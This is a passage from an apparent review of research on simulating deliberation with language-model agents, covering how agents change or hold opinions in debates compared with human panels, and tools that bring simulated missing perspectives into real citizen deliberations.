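Jang and colleagues then added one line to each agent's first speaking prompt, stating which side the agent supported. Among agents whose side came from their own survey answers, the share that switched sides fell from 48% to zero in GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% in the other models. Having the agent argue for its side in an opening speech had about the same effect.

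The line appeared only once, so something else must have kept the agents from changing sides over the next two rounds, and it seems to have been their own speeches. In one test with GPT-6-sol, no agent left the side it had argued for in its opening speech. When the researchers removed an agent's own turns from the transcript before asking for its private answer, 47% switched. Removing the turns of another agent on the same side made no difference. A larger test with all six models showed the same pattern, although the share that switched ranged from 14 to 65%.

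An agent may keep its position to stay consistent with what it has already said, because its own arguments persuade it, or because it treats its stated position as an instruction. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that adding or removing a single sentence can determine whether half the panel changes sides or nobody does. The rate of opinion change in a simulated debate is therefore weak evidence of how open-minded the people it represents would be.

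### Why the transcripts looked healthy

Readers of these debates would have had little reason for suspicion. Two AI judges from other model families scored GPT-6-sol's debates and found that the share of turns responding to a specific earlier point rose from 70% in the first round to 94% in the third. Agents had given an average of 2.3 distinct reasons after their first turn and 4.1 by the end, and most gave reasons for both sides.

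Yet the monologues scored slightly higher than the debates on every quality that the judges could measure in both. The monologues scored 2.15 out of 3 for justification, against 1.95 for the debates, and the differences for respect and appeals to the common good were smaller. Rooms in which a reminder or an opening speech had stopped anyone from changing position scored 1.95 out of 2 for respect, against 1.25 in ordinary debates.

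The Discourse Quality Index and similar measures didn't reveal the problem because they code what speakers write. An agent can mention a colleague's point, praise it and then reach the conclusion it would have reached alone, and its turn will still score well for responding to others. Only a comparison with what the agent does without the colleague can show whether the colleague influenced it, and the debate transcript doesn't contain that information.

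The scores are also fairly rough. When two of the researchers scored a sample of turns themselves, their agreement was only 0.19 for justification and a more reasonable 0.64 for respect, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When GPT-6-sol judged its own debates, it gave them 2.75 for justification, well above the other judges' 1.95.

### Rebuilding the panel from real records

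For the Shin-Kori rerun, Jang and colleagues drew 498 records from the poll's first survey, matching the real panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. Each agent's prompt gave a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion of the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

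| | At the start | After reading | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | No equivalent |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

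The six models' starting figures ranged from 29% to 89%, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5's was statistically compatible with the real panel's. Their average, about 55%, was close to the real figure, but a researcher using only one model could not have known whether its figure was too high or too low.

The agents ranked groups better than the 640 personas had. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points, the models identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Party affiliation, which the earlier personas lacked, may explain this improvement, since Korean parties disagree about nuclear power and the models' training data presumably covers this. The models' estimates of each group's support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

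Reading the summaries lowered the agents' support for resuming construction in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points in Qwen-3.8-flash, whereas a month of study slightly raised the citizen panel's support. The summaries themselves may be partly responsible. Jang and colleagues wrote them for the experiment and made them almost equal in length, but only the case for halting gives an overall verdict, ending with the claim that "the long-term risk exceeds the sunk cost". No Korean citizens read these summaries, so it is unclear whether people would have responded the same way.

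Debate then changed the models' shares by up to 18 points, compared with 0.1 points for the real panel. The final majority for halting was very small in GPT-4.1-mini and more than two to one in DeepSeek-V4.1. The monologue results were within 9 points of the debate results in every model, and were closer than the debate results to the real result in four of the six.

The agents' preference may have come from treating the question as a referendum on nuclear power. Most of the real members also wanted less nuclear power, but they considered that separately from whether to finish two reactors on which the country had already spent a lot of money. Researchers could test this by surveying the agents about their long-term energy preferences.

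### Individual changes in the two panels

Jang and colleagues compared only totals, because the organisers had released individual records only for the first survey. The counts from the 2021 study allow a rough comparison of individuals. Depending on the model, 14 to 35% of agents switched sides during the debates, compared with 3% of the people who already had a side when they arrived.

This comparison is slightly biased against the agents because they had to pick a side each time, while people could say they were undecided. Suppose the 109 undecided members had also had to choose before the meeting and had done so at random. About 50 of the 100 who later took a side would then have appeared to switch. Adding the 11 who really did switch gives 61 people, or about 13% of the panel. Even under this assumption, people would have switched less often than the agents did with any of the six models.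 GPT-6-sol came close at 14%, but its answers change roughly that often when the question is simply repeated.

Jang and colleagues asked the agents a separate question that allowed them to reserve judgment. At the start, between 11 and 67% did so, compared with 35.8% of the panel. After the debate, between 0 and 27% did, compared with 3.3% of the panel. GPT-4.1-mini went from 37 to 9% and Qwen-3.8-flash from 31 to 7%, so some models reproduce the way deliberation helps undecided people reach a view, although they don't reach the same view as the panel.

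### Two attempts to explain the mismatch

In one variant, the researchers told agents which side their real counterparts had chosen in the first survey. The final shares rose to between 43 and 54%, closer to the panel's 59%, but mainly because the researchers had put part of the human result into the prompt. For 30 to 49% of the agents who received this information, it contradicted the answer they had given after reading the summaries, and 88 to 100% of those agents finished on the side they had been told.

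Another possibility is that the models had memorized the poll's outcome. When asked directly, all six answered correctly that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a fictional plant called Garam. No model's result came more than 2 points closer to the real panel's, and three moved further away. In GPT-6-luna's simulation, support for resuming after debate was 19%, compared with 45% under the real name. Memorization may therefore have made some simulations look more accurate than they would be on a new question. However, the fictional version also removed the date and some place names, which could also explain the differences.

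### The same argument from different sources

Jang and colleagues also tested whether the stated source of an argument affects how often agents change sides. They showed each agent a statement opposing the position it had taken after reading the summaries. They kept the wording the same but attributed the statement to the agent's own last turn, to an expert or to another participant, or gave no source. The table shows the percentage of agents that switched to the side the statement supported.

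| Model | Another participant | Expert | No source | Own last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 18.1 | 33.5 | 74.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-6-luna | 57.0 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19.5 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 37.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 18.7 | 14.7 | 36.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 11.2 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 84.9 |

Between 81 and 93% of the agents switched when these statements, which they had never made, were labeled as their own. A person could object that she had said no such thing, but an agent has only the transcript to go on, so a false entry in it works much like a new opinion. This fits the earlier finding that agents hold their position when they can see their own speeches and often abandon it when they can't.

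In every model, an argument from another participant was less effective than the same argument with no source. For GPT-6-sol it had almost no effect, since 18% is close to the 16% of answers that changed when agents answered the earlier policy questions a second time. Giving a fellow participant less weight than an expert can be reasonable, and people may well do it too. It is stranger that experts also persuaded fewer agents than unattributed statements did. Perhaps the models treat a statement with no source as a fact about the discussion, but feel free to disagree with any named speaker. Nobody has run the test on people, so it can't show that the agents discount their peers more than humans do.

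### How far the findings extend

The agents in the simulated poll were given two paragraphs instead of a sourcebook and 11 lectures, and they had no moderators and no experts to question. These differences weaken the comparison of the final results, but they can't explain why the agents' opinions differed from the panel's before the process began. They also don't affect the comparison between debate and monologue, because both simulated versions left out the same things.

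Five facts are also very little to know about a person. More detail might help if it were the right kind. Adding an invented life story to the 640 personas did not bring their answers any closer to the public's. Adding a few of the respondent's opinions on related subjects might work better, but Jang and colleagues did not test this.

They also switched off the models' reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Reasoning might lead a model to give more weight to another panelist's argument, or it might reinforce the model's usual position. In Huang's tests of yes/no questions, more reasoning changed the models' biases without removing them, so it would not necessarily improve the debates. The debates should be rerun with reasoning on before anyone applies these results to every current model.

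All the agents in the study were citizen personas, so applying the results to framework personas is an inference. The failure to match public opinion doesn't apply to framework personas, because a Kantian persona, for example, has no population to match. That failure also matters less if the aim is to give people arguments to consider, a use that Jang and colleagues think is more promising but could not evaluate with their data.

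The results on reminders are more relevant, because a prompt that tells a persona to argue as a Kantian resembles the line stating which side an agent supports, at least on questions where the theory clearly favours one side. Such a persona might hardly change its view, however good the other arguments were. But the pairs of deontologists in Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment did move away from their theory, so an ethical label may constrain an agent's views less than a stated position does.

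## Convergence and conformity: 708 human groups and their simulated counterparts

Jang and colleagues could compare only the totals for their agents and the Korean panel. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected human discussions so that a simulation could follow them person by person. They recruited 2,832 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to 708 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements that divide Americans, such as "Euthanasia can be justified" and "Angels are real". After leaving out groups with dropouts or too many off-topic messages, the researchers had complete records for 697 groups and 2,788 people.

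### One procedure for people and agents

A session lasted 25 to 30 minutes. Each participant privately rated the statement from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree) and gave a reason. Participants then completed three rounds, each with a different partner from their group. In each round, the two partners wrote a short public post, like a tweet, and then chatted online for four minutes under pseudonyms. At the end, everyone privately rated the statement again.

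This setup differs greatly from a citizens' assembly. Participants had no briefing or moderator, and the "group discussion" was a chain of one-to-one chats. But the researchers know exactly what each person had read before writing each message, which is rarely true of a real assembly.

Chuang and colleagues built an agent for every participant. Its prompt contained that person's demographic traits, first rating, the reason for that rating and first public post. Unlike the Korean agents, which had to guess their counterparts' starting opinions, these agents were given them. In the main test, the agents wrote everything after the first post. In an easier test, they read the real conversation and wrote only the next message.

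### How much the groups converged

The main measure is the change in the standard deviation of the four members' ratings. If two members rate a statement 2 and two rate it 5, and one member then moves from 5 to 4, the standard deviation falls by about 0.2. The table shows the average change for groups the researchers set aside for testing. Fine-tuning here means further training on the human messages.

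| | Public posts | Private ratings | Public, after fine-tuning | Private, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.085 | −0.096 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.179 | −0.345 | −0.106 | −0.062 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.326 | −0.579 | −0.145 | −0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.348 | −0.476 | −0.118 | −0.222 |

People's opinions barely converged. Before fine-tuning, the agents' private ratings converged between three and a half and six times as much.

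The evidence is weaker for public posts. The standard errors of the human average (0.17) and Llama's average (0.14) are both larger than the gap between the two averages. In a second test, on held-out topics, Llama's public posts converged by 0.101 and people's by 0.113. Qwen and Mistral converged far more than people in both tests, so the general finding looks sound, but the results don't show that every model exaggerates every kind of convergence.

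The agents' private ratings also converged more than their public posts did. If the agents had agreed only to be polite to their partners, the posts should have converged more.

The agents' opinions also changed differently from people's. In a subset of 39 groups, people's average private rating fell by 0.36 points, while the Llama agents' rose by 0.14. People were also more likely than the agents to stay at the ends of the scale. One participant started out certain that news organisations do a bad job of reporting on political leaders, complained throughout about billionaire owners, and finished just as certain. The corresponding Llama agent said it had changed its mind and ended at 6, the opposite end of the scale.

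### How far a conversation moves someone

To describe the human changes, Chuang and colleagues fitted a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, in which each new opinion is a weighted average of the person's own opinion and the partner's:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \alpha\, x_{\text{own}} + (1-\alpha)\, x_{\text{partner}}$$

The best-fitting $\alpha$ was 0.857 for public posts and 0.924 for private ratings. In one round, someone at 2 whose partner is at 5 would therefore move to about 2.4 in public and 2.2 in private. This is a useful benchmark for how little a short conversation changes opinions, but it is rough because the fit uses only the first of the three partners.

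The fitted model also shouldn't be read as a description of what each person does. In simulations of whole groups, it made public opinion converge by 0.37, more than four times as much as among people. A rule that always averages two opinions will always bring them closer. People also keep their opinions, move away from their partners and change their answers for their own reasons, which helps to keep a group's opinions apart.

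The agents moved towards their partners' positions more strongly than people did, and Chuang and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain the excessive convergence. It probably does, but the measure can register movement towards a partner even when the partner has no influence. Someone who starts at 1 can only move up, and nearly every partner will be higher on the scale. Even if the person's second answer were just a noisy repeat of the first, it would look like movement towards the partner. The same is true of an agent that drifts to the middle whatever it reads. Without a sealed monologue for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the movement comes from the partner.

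### Training agents on what people wrote

An earlier version of the study reported that fine-tuning improved surface features of the agents' messages, such as their length and wording, but not their stance. The latest version reports that both improved. On average, the Llama agents' final explanations were 49 words longer than the human ones before fine-tuning and 9 words longer after. The average error in predicting a private rating fell from 1.81 points to 0.98 on the six-point scale.

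This training rewards a model for producing the next human message. In many of those messages, people repeat what they already think, so a model that imitates them will learn some of that stubbornness. Still, it isn't obvious that the training should have improved stance, because the model could learn to sound as terse as an internet comment while still changing its position too easily.

Part of the improvement may therefore come from agents learning to stay close to their first ratings. This would make them more realistic, since most people's ratings change little, but it is different from learning which arguments change someone's mind. The fine-tuned agents still responded to their partners, and the strength of their response was closer to that of humans. An error of nearly a full point is still large for agents that had been given the person's first rating and reason.

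Fine-tuning also helped less on unfamiliar topics. On these topics, Qwen's private ratings converged by 0.298 after training and Mistral's by 0.201, compared with 0.081 for people. All these results may slightly overstate how well fine-tuning works, because the researchers used examples from the test data to decide which stage of training to keep.

The three models in the table are small, and a hospital or government would probably not choose any of them for a persona panel. Chuang and colleagues tested seven models, including some of OpenAI's, but fine-tuned only these three.

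### Debating in parallel and in turn

The American conversations all followed the same format. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested the effect of changing it. They chose the 1,000 everyday dilemmas that had most divided commenters on the Reddit forum that Liu and colleagues also used. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated who was to blame. They could find the narrator at fault, not at fault, everyone at fault or nobody at fault, or ask for more information. The researchers ran 15,000 debates among these models and another 15,000 with open models. None of the debaters had a persona, so the results show how models behave by default. Newer models have since replaced the three named models.

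In a parallel debate, each model gives its first verdict without seeing the others'. If they disagree, each reads what the others wrote and answers again, for up to four rounds. In a sequential debate, the models answer one after another, so the second speaker has read the first speaker's verdict before giving its own. The instructions were to look for the correct verdict and to change verdicts if necessary, but not just to agree with the others.

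In the parallel debates, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in 0.6 to 3.1% of dilemmas, compared with 28 to 41% for the other two models. These percentages include the many dilemmas on which a pair agreed immediately and had nothing to revise. The last column of the table excludes those dilemmas.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | Revised, out of all dilemmas | Revised, out of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
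| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 33.9% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% | Claude 83%, GPT-4.1 9% |
| Gemini and GPT-4.1 | 46.4% | Gemini 41.2%, GPT-4.1 0.6% | Gemini 89%, GPT-4.1 1% |
| Claude and Gemini | About 50% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | About 70% each |

GPT-4.1 largely decided the outcome of its debates. It reached a late agreement with Claude on 24.5% of dilemmas but revised its verdict on at most 3.1%, so at least 87% of those agreements must have matched its opening verdict. With Gemini, the figure is at least 98%. GPT-4.1 also cleared the narrator in 79 to 85% of its opening verdicts, compared with 51 to 56% for Claude and Gemini. A panel that mixes models to avoid the bias of any single one could still end up with the bias of the model that changes its verdict least often.

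In at least 12% of all dilemmas, Gemini changed its verdict but still disagreed with GPT-4.1.

The models' reasons also became more alike. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label up to five values in each explanation. GPT-4.1 tended to appeal to personal autonomy and honest communication, and the others more to empathetic dialogue. In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap in values grew by 30 to 60%, compared with 6 to 17% where the models never agreed. Models that adopted their opponent's verdict may have also reused its reasons, which is a simpler explanation than that the models came to share a moral outlook.

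### Why speaking order matters

In sequential debates, GPT-4.1 went from being the most stubborn model to being one of the two most compliant. It and Gemini conformed much more than Claude did, and the order of speaking strongly affected their verdicts. To separate the two tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave each possible verdict a score. Leaving out the terms for the model's general preferences and for the particular dilemma, and combining their separate terms for earlier rounds and the current one, the score is

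$$\text{score}(v) = \alpha \cdot [\text{own last verdict was } v] + \gamma \cdot [\text{number of others who chose } v]$$

The bracket after $\alpha$ is 1 if the model chose $v$ last time and 0 if it didn't. A higher score makes a verdict more likely. The researchers call $\alpha$ inertia and $\gamma$ conformity.

A model can be strongly inclined both to keep its own earlier verdict and to agree with a colleague. Suppose, for illustration, the first tendency has strength $\alpha = 3$ and the second $\gamma = 2$, and the model has no other reason to prefer "at fault" or "not at fault". If it speaks second, after a colleague has said "at fault", it has no earlier verdict to keep and will agree 88% of the time. If it has already said "not at fault" before hearing the same colleague, it will switch only 27% of the time. The same model could therefore look obstinate in one format and easily led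 in the other, which may be what happened with GPT-4.1.

It also means that the share of agents that change their answers is a poor measure of conformity in a sequential debate, because a model that copies the first speaker straight away conforms without changing its answer.

When a persona panel speaks in turn, the speaking order can affect the outcome unnoticed. If a consequentialist always opens the debate, its influence may come from speaking first, as an earlier study of first-speaker bias also suggests. Testing all 720 possible orders of six personas is impractical, but a program can randomize the order for each run. It can also collect everyone's private verdict before the first speech, as Jang and colleagues did.

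### Drift towards the model's own position

The base model's own leanings can also make agents converge. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld et al., 2024) reported that agents told to argue as political partisans drifted towards the position the model already favoured.

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, found such a drift in one small model but not in another. A hundred agents repeatedly debated in pairs whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Half began strongly agreeing and half strongly disagreeing. Where agents often met opponents, those running on Llama 3.2 3B moved towards agreeing, even in runs where only 30% had agreed at the start. Those running on Gemma 3 4B hardly moved until the program showed them their neighbours' opinions.

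The statement was always that the ship was the same, so the Llama agents may have been drawn to the word "agree" more than to any view about ships. The prompt also confusingly offered agents the option to "ignore" their *original opinion*, but the program treated that answer as ignoring the opponent and left the agent's opinion unchanged.

Drift is easiest to recognise when a group ends up outside the range of its starting opinions. Compromise can't take a group that starts between 2 and 3 to 6, but two of the agents in Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment on utilitarian judgment made that move. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found movement outside the starting range in some model families and not in others. It traces the difference to an "anchor", a position that pulls on an agent throughout the discussion. The anchor was the agent's own first opinion in the families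 that stayed within the range, and a different position in the others.

### Newer models, with and without discussion

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) provides the best evidence on more recent models. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds. After each round, they answered six questions, three of them worded in the opposite direction so that an agent agreeing with everything would score as neutral. In a control condition, the agents answered the same questions 20 times without any discussion.

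The table shows the standard deviation of final opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. The mixed panels began at 0.47. The committed panels consisted of personas firmly assigned to one side or the other.

| Model | Mixed panel, no discussion | Mixed panel, discussion | Committed panel, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
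| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Discussion reduced the spread compared with the control only in the two OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5's agents converged just as much when they never heard each other, and Claude Sonnet 5's agents ended up further apart with discussion than without it. Read on its own, the middle column would wrongly suggest that discussion brought every panel closer together.

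Without discussion, every committed persona stayed on its assigned side for all 20 rounds in all five models tested this way. With discussion, 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents ended on the opposite side. The two camps stayed well apart in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies became more extreme. So a strong persona prompt that keeps an agent on its assigned side when it is alone can still fail once other agents argue with it.

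This is a reason for caution with framework personas, since a Kantian who gives up Kantianism in the tenth round no longer represents that view. But the other agents' arguments may not have caused the change. Agents in the control condition answered questions but wrote no statements, and writing alone produced much of the movement in the Korean experiments. A control in which each agent writes statements without seeing the others' would settle the question.

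The models also differed when Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues let agents choose which peers to hear. GPT-4.1's agents mostly chose others who shared their views, which kept the two camps apart, while GPT-5.6-sol's agents showed no such preference. The models ranked much the same when the topic changed to a four-day working week, but each result rests on only three to five runs. Both topics also concern economic policy, and nobody has shown that the ranking would hold for a dilemma about ventilators.

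### Too compliant or too stubborn?

The American agents conceded too much to their partners, which seems to conflict with the Korean experiments. There, an argument persuaded fewer agents when it came from another participant than when it had no source, so the agents apparently discounted their partners' arguments.

How much the agents converged depended partly on whether they could see their own earlier opinions. When Chuang and colleagues removed the first rating and first post from the prompts of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, the convergence of their private ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.59, and that of their public posts from 0.28 to 0.57. Jang and colleagues found a similar effect when they hid agents' own speeches, so some of the agents' apparent resistance to others' arguments may come from reading their own.

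This creates a problem for experiments that show agents both their own previous message and their neighbours'. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), which measured how alike GPT-4o agents' texts became, acknowledges that part of the effect could come from agents repeating themselves. The similarity also appeared and disappeared with the neighbours' messages, rather than building up over time as it would have if the agents had gradually persuaded one another.

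Showing agents their own recent opinions doesn't keep every model from changing sides, however. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues did this in each round, and many of the Claude Opus 5 agents still switched. Models also seem to follow different rules when they update their opinions. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents running on DeepSeek V3 averaged their opinions almost exactly as DeGroot's formula predicts, while those running on Mistral Large matched it least closely.

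The studies also use different baselines. Jang and colleagues compared debates with monologues, so they could subtract the opinion shifts that would have happened without a debate. Chuang and colleagues compared agents with people, so their figures include those shifts. An agent that drifts to the model's default answer regardless of its partner would count as barely influenced in the Jang study and as converging too much in the Chuang study.

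Running the American agents through a sealed monologue would show how much of their convergence is drift of this kind. The human participants also need a control group, whose members would rate the same statements twice with an unrelated task in between.

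## Simulated voices brought into real deliberations

The simulated Americans gave way too easily, and the simulated Koreans drifted to their models' own positions, so neither group could stand in for the people it represented. These faults matter less when people deliberate and a persona only supplies an argument missing from their discussion, because the persona doesn't have to predict what a public would decide. The case for this use is stronger than the claim that personas can replace a mini-public, and it draws on political theory that predates language models.

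### Representing viewpoints instead of people

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, argue that a democratic forum can represent discourses as well as people. They define a discourse as a shared way of understanding an issue, including assumptions about who can act and why. On crime, for example, one discourse stresses offenders' psychology and favours retribution, while another treats crime as a rational choice and favours deterrence. A third attributes crime to social conditions, and a fourth attributes it to the offender's broken ties to other people.

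Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a Chamber of Discourses, in which every relevant discourse would have articulate advocates, however few people held it. They argue that policies improve when critics attack them from all sides. Allocating seats by popularity could do harm, because a group that starts with a strong majority may polarise further in that direction. They also see a use for viewpoints that nobody holds. For example, the Catholic Church used to appoint a "devil's advocate" to argue against each candidate for sainthood, even if nobody opposed the candidate.

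Their other main argument is that most people hold more than one discourse. A government employee may agree with one party on moral grounds but vote for its rival because she fears for her job. Her vote reflects only that fear, whereas a chamber of discourses would represent both her moral views and her concern about her job.

A lottery is an unreliable way to include every discourse in a small group. If a share $s$ of the public holds a discourse, the chance that a random group of $n$ people contains nobody who holds it is

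$$(1-s)^n$$

If 5% of the public holds a view, the chance that nobody in a randomly selected group holds it is 46% for a group of 15 and less than 1% for an assembly of 100. But assemblies do much of their talking at small tables, and about 60% of tables of ten would have nobody who holds that view.

Dryzek and Niemeyer would therefore identify the discourses first and then look for people to represent them. They could do this with Q methodology, in which people sort 35 to 60 statements about an issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". Statistical analysis then identifies a few typical sorting patterns and scores how closely each person matches each one. In a study of Russia in the late 1990s, one pattern reflected support for economic development under a disciplined autocracy. The two people who matched it most closely were a student and a construction worker who claimed not to care about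 politics. A draw that balanced age and occupation would have included such people only by chance.

A panel of framework personas, with one seat per outlook, therefore makes more sense as a chamber of discourses than as a random sample. Even a persona's stubbornness can be useful. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that people strongly attached to a single discourse could make presentations to a more moderate group, which would then weigh them. If personas gave the presentations and only citizens weighed them and voted, it would hardly matter that a persona's vote means little.

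The fit is still imperfect because an ethical theory isn't the same as a discourse. Zohny's ADEPT, which he presents as exploratory, takes several of its personas from moral philosophy. Mapping the discourses at the Maryland and Texas ventilator forums would probably have revealed one about obligations to family and another about how hospitals treat the uninsured, and perhaps none that resembled Kantianism. A designer who chooses personas from a textbook can include every theory and still leave out a view that is common among the public.

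### Imagining what absent people would say

Millions of people can't all talk to one another, so in *Reflective Democracy* (2003) the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed "deliberation within", in which each person privately imagines how a proposal would look to people in other situations and what objections they would make. This works only if people know enough about those others to imagine them well.

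Some evidence suggests that private reflection accounts for much of the attitude change in real mini-publics. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. This was only one jury, and information normally comes first, when more people have yet to change their minds. *Sortition and the need for Internal Deliberation*, a blog post about a draft conference paper, goes further and recommends that randomly selected citizens imagine other people's views instead of talking, though it describes its experimental findings as tentative.

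If Goodin is right, a persona could improve a deliberation without being able to deliberate. Like a livelier briefing booklet, it would help members imagine objections from people who aren't there. The test would be whether members then think about the issue more carefully or more broadly.

### The Empty Chair

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) built a tool for this purpose and tested it in a three-day student assembly on how a university should meet its climate targets. The 19 students were paid volunteers who already cared about sustainability, and no staff took part. The assembly therefore represented the university poorly, which made it a good place to test a tool that supplies missing views.

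The students used the tool for an hour, in four groups, while they prepared questions for a panel of experts:

1. For the first half-hour they talked as usual, and the tool transcribed the conversation.
2. The language model GPT-4o used the transcript to write biographies of three people whose perspectives were missing. The instructions required at least one of them to have little interest in sustainability.
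3. The students read the biographies and chose a character. The model then wrote, in that character's voice, what the character disagreed with and what the conversation had left out.
4. The group discussed whether to take these concerns into account. The facilitator could also ask the model for a question that the character might put to the experts.

Many of the characters were local business owners or staff who maintained the campus. One owner complained that students, in their enthusiasm, might overlook economic realities. A student told the group that another owner, Tony, cared about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it.

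The students rated the tool favourably on what appears to be a seven-point scale, giving it 6.16 for prompting discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness. They rated the generated questions lower, at 5.42, and some found them too general. This may be because the model was prompted to keep questions "relatively general" and not too specific to the character's background. The groups didn't adopt most of the questions, although at least two used versions of those about small businesses.

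The students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability. The average rose from 4.84 before the assembly to 5.53 shortly after the session. But the students had spent the rest of that day in other discussions, so Fulay and Roy don't attribute the change to the tool.

There was no comparison group either. The idea for the tool came from an earlier assembly where students had struggled to play assigned characters convincingly, but Fulay and Roy didn't test it against role-play or against something simpler, such as asking each group to list who was missing. Most groups of students could probably have thought of local businesses from that prompt alone.

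### Personas compared with a search for common ground

Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, did include a comparison, and they based their personas on real opinions from a Dutch consultation on climate policy with more than 12,000 participants. A program grouped the responses into clusters of people with similar views and backgrounds, and a language model turned each cluster into a persona with attitudes, motives and typical arguments.

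The researchers then recruited 16 master's students and split them into four groups of four. Each group held two 15-minute online discussions, one about making homeowners improve their buildings' energy performance and the other about expanding offshore wind power. After every two and a half minutes of conversation, the chat froze for 30 seconds while an AI system running on DeepSeek-V4 posted a message.

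Each group held two discussions. In one, a system looked for the persona most clearly missing from the conversation. It then posted a short profile of that persona and a counterargument, with evidence from a library of documents on both sides of the issue. In the other, the system acted as a facilitator. It summarised what members agreed on, noted remaining differences and suggested a compromise, using evidence from the same library.

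With the missing personas, fewer students moved further in the direction their group already leaned, and most groups' average opinions became more moderate. With the facilitator, two of the four groups moved further in their original direction. The clearest case was a group where three of the four members opposed the policy from the start. A facilitator looking for common ground in such a group will mostly find opposition, and summarising that opposition may make it look even more like the group's settled view.

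The personas did not make students more likely to move *against* their group's leaning. This is compatible with the moderate averages, because an average also depends on movement with the group. If two students move with the group and two move against it by the same amount, the average doesn't change. If only one moves with the group and two still move against it, the average becomes more moderate.

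Students also rated the personas higher than the facilitator for bringing in persuasive arguments (5.17 against 3.98). The gap was smaller for easing the pressure to conform (4.50 against 3.86), and ratings for respect and empathy differed little. Xia and colleagues conclude that the personas worked mainly by supplying information. They suggest that a simulated person lacks the social presence of a real group member.

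The study had only four groups, so one unusual conversation could change the overall result, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not conclusive. Each group also discussed a different policy with each system, so some of the apparent effect could come from the policies. A discussion without AI would show whether the personas reduced polarisation or the facilitator increased it. This matters because the like-minded Finnish groups had human moderators and still did not polarise.

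The experiment also can't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the argument. If the personas worked by supplying information, the same counterargument might have worked just as well without a profile. This matters because the profile is the basis for claiming that the argument represents somebody's views.

### Personas modelled on assembly members

Neither experiment tested whether a model reasons like people who hold a given viewpoint. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* bases language models on the discursive profiles of people in real citizens' assemblies to see whether the models reproduce those people's patterns of reasoning, and so whether they could supply perspectives that a small forum lacks. The European Consortium for Political Research has made only the abstract openly available, and the abstract gives no results.

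Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports a similar pilot that does have results. It uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who see an issue in similar ways also want similar policies. Before and after a discussion, each participant rates a set of statements about the issue and ranks some policy options. For every pair of participants, the researcher calculates how strongly their ratings correlate ($\rho_C$) and how strongly their rankings do ($\rho_P$). The index depends on the average gap between the two:

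$$\text{DRI} = 1 - 2 \times \text{average of } |\rho_C - \rho_P|$$

Suppose two people's ratings on an issue correlate at 0.6 but their policy rankings correlate at only 0.2, which gives them a score of 0.2 on the index. If discussion raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.5, their score rises to 0.8. People who disagree about everything can also score well if their policy choices differ about as much as their views of the issue. Across 12 human assemblies, the index rose by an average of 0.099.

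For the pilot, Flechtner sorted the members of each of three assemblies into five clusters by the opinions they held before deliberating. A language model described each cluster's outlook in a paragraph or so, without mentioning age, sex or occupation. Five agents, one for each cluster, then debated the assembly's topic. Across 60 debates, the index fell by 0.058, which is not statistically significant.

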